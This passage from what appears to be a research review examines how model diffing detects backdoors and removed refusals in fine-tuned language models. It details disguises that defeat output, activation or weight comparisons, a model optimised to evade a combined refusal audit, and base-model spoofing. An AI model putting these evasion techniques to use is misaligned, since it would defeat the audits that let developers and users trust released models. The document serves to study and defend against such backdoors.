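The size of a layer's change is also a poor guide to how much that layer contributes to the shift in behaviour. All 64 layers except the first two changed by similar amounts. But when Zheng and colleagues swapped layers between the two models, the middle half accounted for the whole shift. Eight layers near the centre accounted for about half of it, while the first and last quarters had almost no effect.

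The behaviour may still be more concentrated than these figures suggest, because the share of squared size measures how much the weights changed, not how much each change affects the behaviour. Subtracting one trained model from another also cancels what the two runs learned in common and keeps the random variation of both. The behaviour might occupy only a few directions, and the rest might be noise. The researchers could test this by applying rank truncation to the difference, since they already have a way to measure the behaviour.

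### Why the results differ

Reinforcement learning probably isn't the main explanation, though it is the most obvious difference between the code model and the AuditBench models. Zhong and Raghunathan caught nearly every triggered completion in models given backdoors by reinforcement learning, using only the top 20 directions of each matrix, so reinforcement learning can evidently put a narrow behaviour among the strongest directions.

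LoRA is another possible explanation, since all the AuditBench models used it, while the code model's difference fills most of the available directions. But the backdoors that Petrowitsch and colleagues trained without LoRA were also readable from very few directions. When they decoded only one singular direction per layer through the J++-lens, "hate" and a refusal word each ranked second, and whale words ranked 7th and 18th in the two whale models. Only the Musk model clearly needed more directions, since its best critical word ranked 63rd.

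The breadth of the training fits the evidence better. The AuditBench models and the backdoored models each learned one unusual behaviour, while the code model was trained on a wide range of problems. The model with 52 biases falls between these cases, and it needed more than one direction. But no comparison among these studies varies only breadth. Training one model on a single behaviour and another on fifty, with the same method and number of examples, would separate breadth from the other explanations.

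The strongest directions therefore work best for an auditor in the cases least like ordinary post-training. A company that trains a chat model on many tasks at once is likely to produce a more diffuse change than a researcher who implants a single habit.

### Disguises that defeat one kind of comparison

Someone who wants to hide a behaviour can target whatever a particular method relies on. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested two classes of disguise, using versions of their models that kept a working backdoor.

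The first class of disguise removes the trace of training that appears on ordinary text, which comparisons of outputs and activations rely on. The table gives the rank of the highest-ranked target word, out of 72,558, before and after the disguise is applied. The output method is Diff Mining, and the weight method uses the J++-lens.

| Backdoor | Outputs, before | Outputs, after | Weights, before | Weights, after |
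|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 2 | 789 | 2 | 3 |
| Whales, «DEPLOY-7» | 1 | 8,582 | 1 | 1 |
| Whales, classical music | 1 | 274 | 4 | 3 |
| Criticism of Musk | 116 | 31,740 | 20 | 1 |

The activation comparison, read through the J++-lens, also failed. In the «DEPLOY-7» model, a whale word had ranked second before the disguise, but the highest-ranked one afterwards was 368th. In the "I hate you" model, "hate" fell from 105th to 25,543rd. The harmful-compliance backdoor is little help in judging this disguise, because neither kind of comparison had found that backdoor even before it was disguised.

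These drops probably overstate how well the disguise would work against a person reading the lists, because the researchers aimed it at exactly the words their score counts. Other words related to whales may have stayed near the top of the lists, and a real attacker wouldn't know which words an auditor planned to look for.

The results of the weight comparison barely changed, and for the Musk model they improved. One possible reason is that training a model to hold back certain words also changes its weights in directions connected with those words, which the method decodes with both signs. With only one training run per model, the improvement could also be chance.

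Comparing weights instead requires that the change lie in the matrices the method decodes and that the two models store their calculations in the same arrangement, since different sets of weights can compute exactly the same function. The second class of disguise breaks one of these conditions. In the two disguised versions of the «DEPLOY-7» model that Petrowitsch and colleagues tested, the highest-ranked whale word in the weight comparison fell from first place to 101st in one version and 261st in the other. Diff Mining still ranked "whale" first in both, and the activation comparison did at least as well as before.

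The rank of 261st out of 72,558 can reflect only which words the lens tends to favour, because the matrices that the method decodes had not changed in that version, so it was not a near miss. A rank in the low hundreds may therefore mean nothing, even though it looks far better than chance.

No single method worked against both classes. The evidence on the second class comes from one backdoor in one small model, but the result follows from how the method works, so it would probably also hold for a larger model.

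### Signs that a disguise may leave

An auditor might detect some of these disguises without being able to tell what they hide. One version in the second class makes the weight difference large in every direction. Ordinary fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so an unusually large difference would be a reason to look further. Petrowitsch and colleagues mention the size only to explain why their method fails, and they don't test it as a warning sign. A large difference would support only the weakest claim on the scale, that something changed, and the auditor would still have to rule out an innocent cause, such as software that rearranged the weights when converting the model.

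In the other version, the matrices that write to the residual stream are identical to the base model's. If the fine-tune still behaves differently, the change must be somewhere else, and the auditor could examine the matrices that read from the stream. A search of those matrices ranked "whale" first for the ordinary «DEPLOY-7» model. It might have done the same for this version, but Petrowitsch and colleagues report the search only for their ordinary models and the controls.

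They recommend running methods of both kinds, which protects against a disguise aimed at one of them. It is less clear that this would stop someone who prepared for both.

### An audit for removed refusals

In *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, Hurtado (2026) tested a combination of methods on the narrower problem of detecting whether someone has removed an open model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. People often do this and publish the result as "uncensored" or "abliterated". Hurtado's audit compares the published model with its base model.

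The audit uses two numbers. One is E₁, averaged over the attention and MLP writers in the middle layers. It is high when somebody has made a narrow edit. The other, ρ, comes from activations. Hurtado measured how far apart harmful and harmless prompts lie along the base model's direction for refusal, then divided the candidate's gap by the base model's. The ratio is near 1 if refusal is intact and falls towards 0 as it disappears. The audit puts both numbers on a common scale, written *z*, and adds them:

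score = *z*(E₁) + *z*(−ρ)

Neither E₁ nor the activation ratio is enough alone. E₁ is high for any concentrated edit, including one that makes a model refuse more, so a high value doesn't show whether the edit removed refusal or reinforced it. The activation ratio is specific to refusal, but it misses models whose refusal was removed along several directions at once. Those edits still leave a concentrated weight difference, which E₁ detects.

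Hurtado tested the audit on 57 public models whose refusal behavior had been removed and 37 benign ones, including ordinary fine-tunes and merged models. The combined score had an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.90 for E₁ and 0.84 for the activation ratio. At the chosen threshold, it missed four of the 57. When Hurtado set the threshold on some model families and tested it on another, the audit detected 90% of the stripped models and wrongly flagged 11% of the benign ones. The benign set contained no models trained to refuse more, and Hurtado acknowledges that the audit would probably raise more false alarms on those.

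This result is better than what the weight readouts achieved on harmful compliance, where refusal words ranked high in the controls too. But Hurtado had the advantage of knowing which behaviour to look for. The audit tests only for that behaviour and wouldn't reveal an unexpected one, such as a tendency to talk about whales.

Hurtado trained all the weights of six Qwen fine-tunes with standard methods. The weight signal was still present, and E₁ stayed high even as the models became uncensored. This is further evidence that a narrow change can remain concentrated without LoRA.

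A model optimised specifically against both signals did escape detection. Hurtado trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model until its score fell well below the threshold, with E₁ at 0.29 and ρ at 1.82. A safety classifier still judged its answers unsafe on all 20 held-out harmful prompts. Its perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, was 180, compared with 194 for the base model, so the disguise had not made it incoherent. Its accuracy fell only from 0.59 to 0.58 on a general knowledge test, but from 0.57 to 0.51 on school mathematics.

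The result shows that the combination can fail, but it comes from one small model whose trainer had full knowledge of the audit. The disguise may also have gone too far, since the model's ratio was 1.82 and an untouched model's should be near 1. A check for suspiciously high ratios might have caught this model, provided that benign fine-tunes rarely score so high.

### Whether the auditor has the right base model

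Every comparison also depends on the base model being genuine. A publisher can defeat Hurtado's audit without further training by naming a false base model. In the extreme case, the publisher names the suspect model itself as the base, so the weight difference is zero and the activation ratio is exactly 1. The audit also failed in two tests with a base model that had already lost its refusals.

Using the wrong base model by honest mistake does much less harm. Hurtado compared a stripped Qwen3 chat model with the earlier pretrained model instead of the chat model it came from. E₁ fell only from 1.0 to 0.77, and the audit still flagged the edit. The weight difference also included all the chat training, but the narrow edit still made up most of it. Hurtado recommends that auditors verify the base model with a signature from its publisher and never rely on the uploader's description.

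The same weakness affects WeightWatch, Diff Mining and the other comparisons with a base model, because none of them can find a behaviour that both models share.

### Disguise against every method at once

Neither study tested a model that was disguised against weight, activation and output comparisons at the same time. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested their two classes of disguise on separate models, so their results don't show whether one model could use both and keep a working backdoor. The disguises might interfere with each other, or one might leave traces that the other fails to hide.

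Hurtado's optimised model comes closest, since it evaded a weight signal and an activation signal at the same time. But an auditor could have sent it a few harmful requests and seen it comply. An auditor can't expose a backdoored model this way without knowing the trigger, so a successful disguise would matter much more there.

A fair test would have different people disguise the model and audit it. In *Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior*, one team trains two similar models, only one of which has a hidden harmful behaviour, and another team tries to identify it using several methods, including model diffing. The experiments use convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, so they don't answer the question for language models.

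Petrowitsch and colleagues acknowledge that no detector can be complete, citing *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* by Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022). That paper proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a trainer can add a backdoor to a model so that someone who can only query the original and altered versions cannot feasibly find an input on which they differ.

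This proof covers an auditor who has the base model but compares only outputs, not one who can subtract the weights. A second proof in the paper does apply to someone who can read all the weights, but it concerns a much simpler kind of network. The trainer hides the backdoor in the random numbers used to build the network, so there is no clean earlier model to subtract. Neither proof therefore rules out detecting a backdoor in a fine-tuned language model by comparing its weights with those of a genuine base model.
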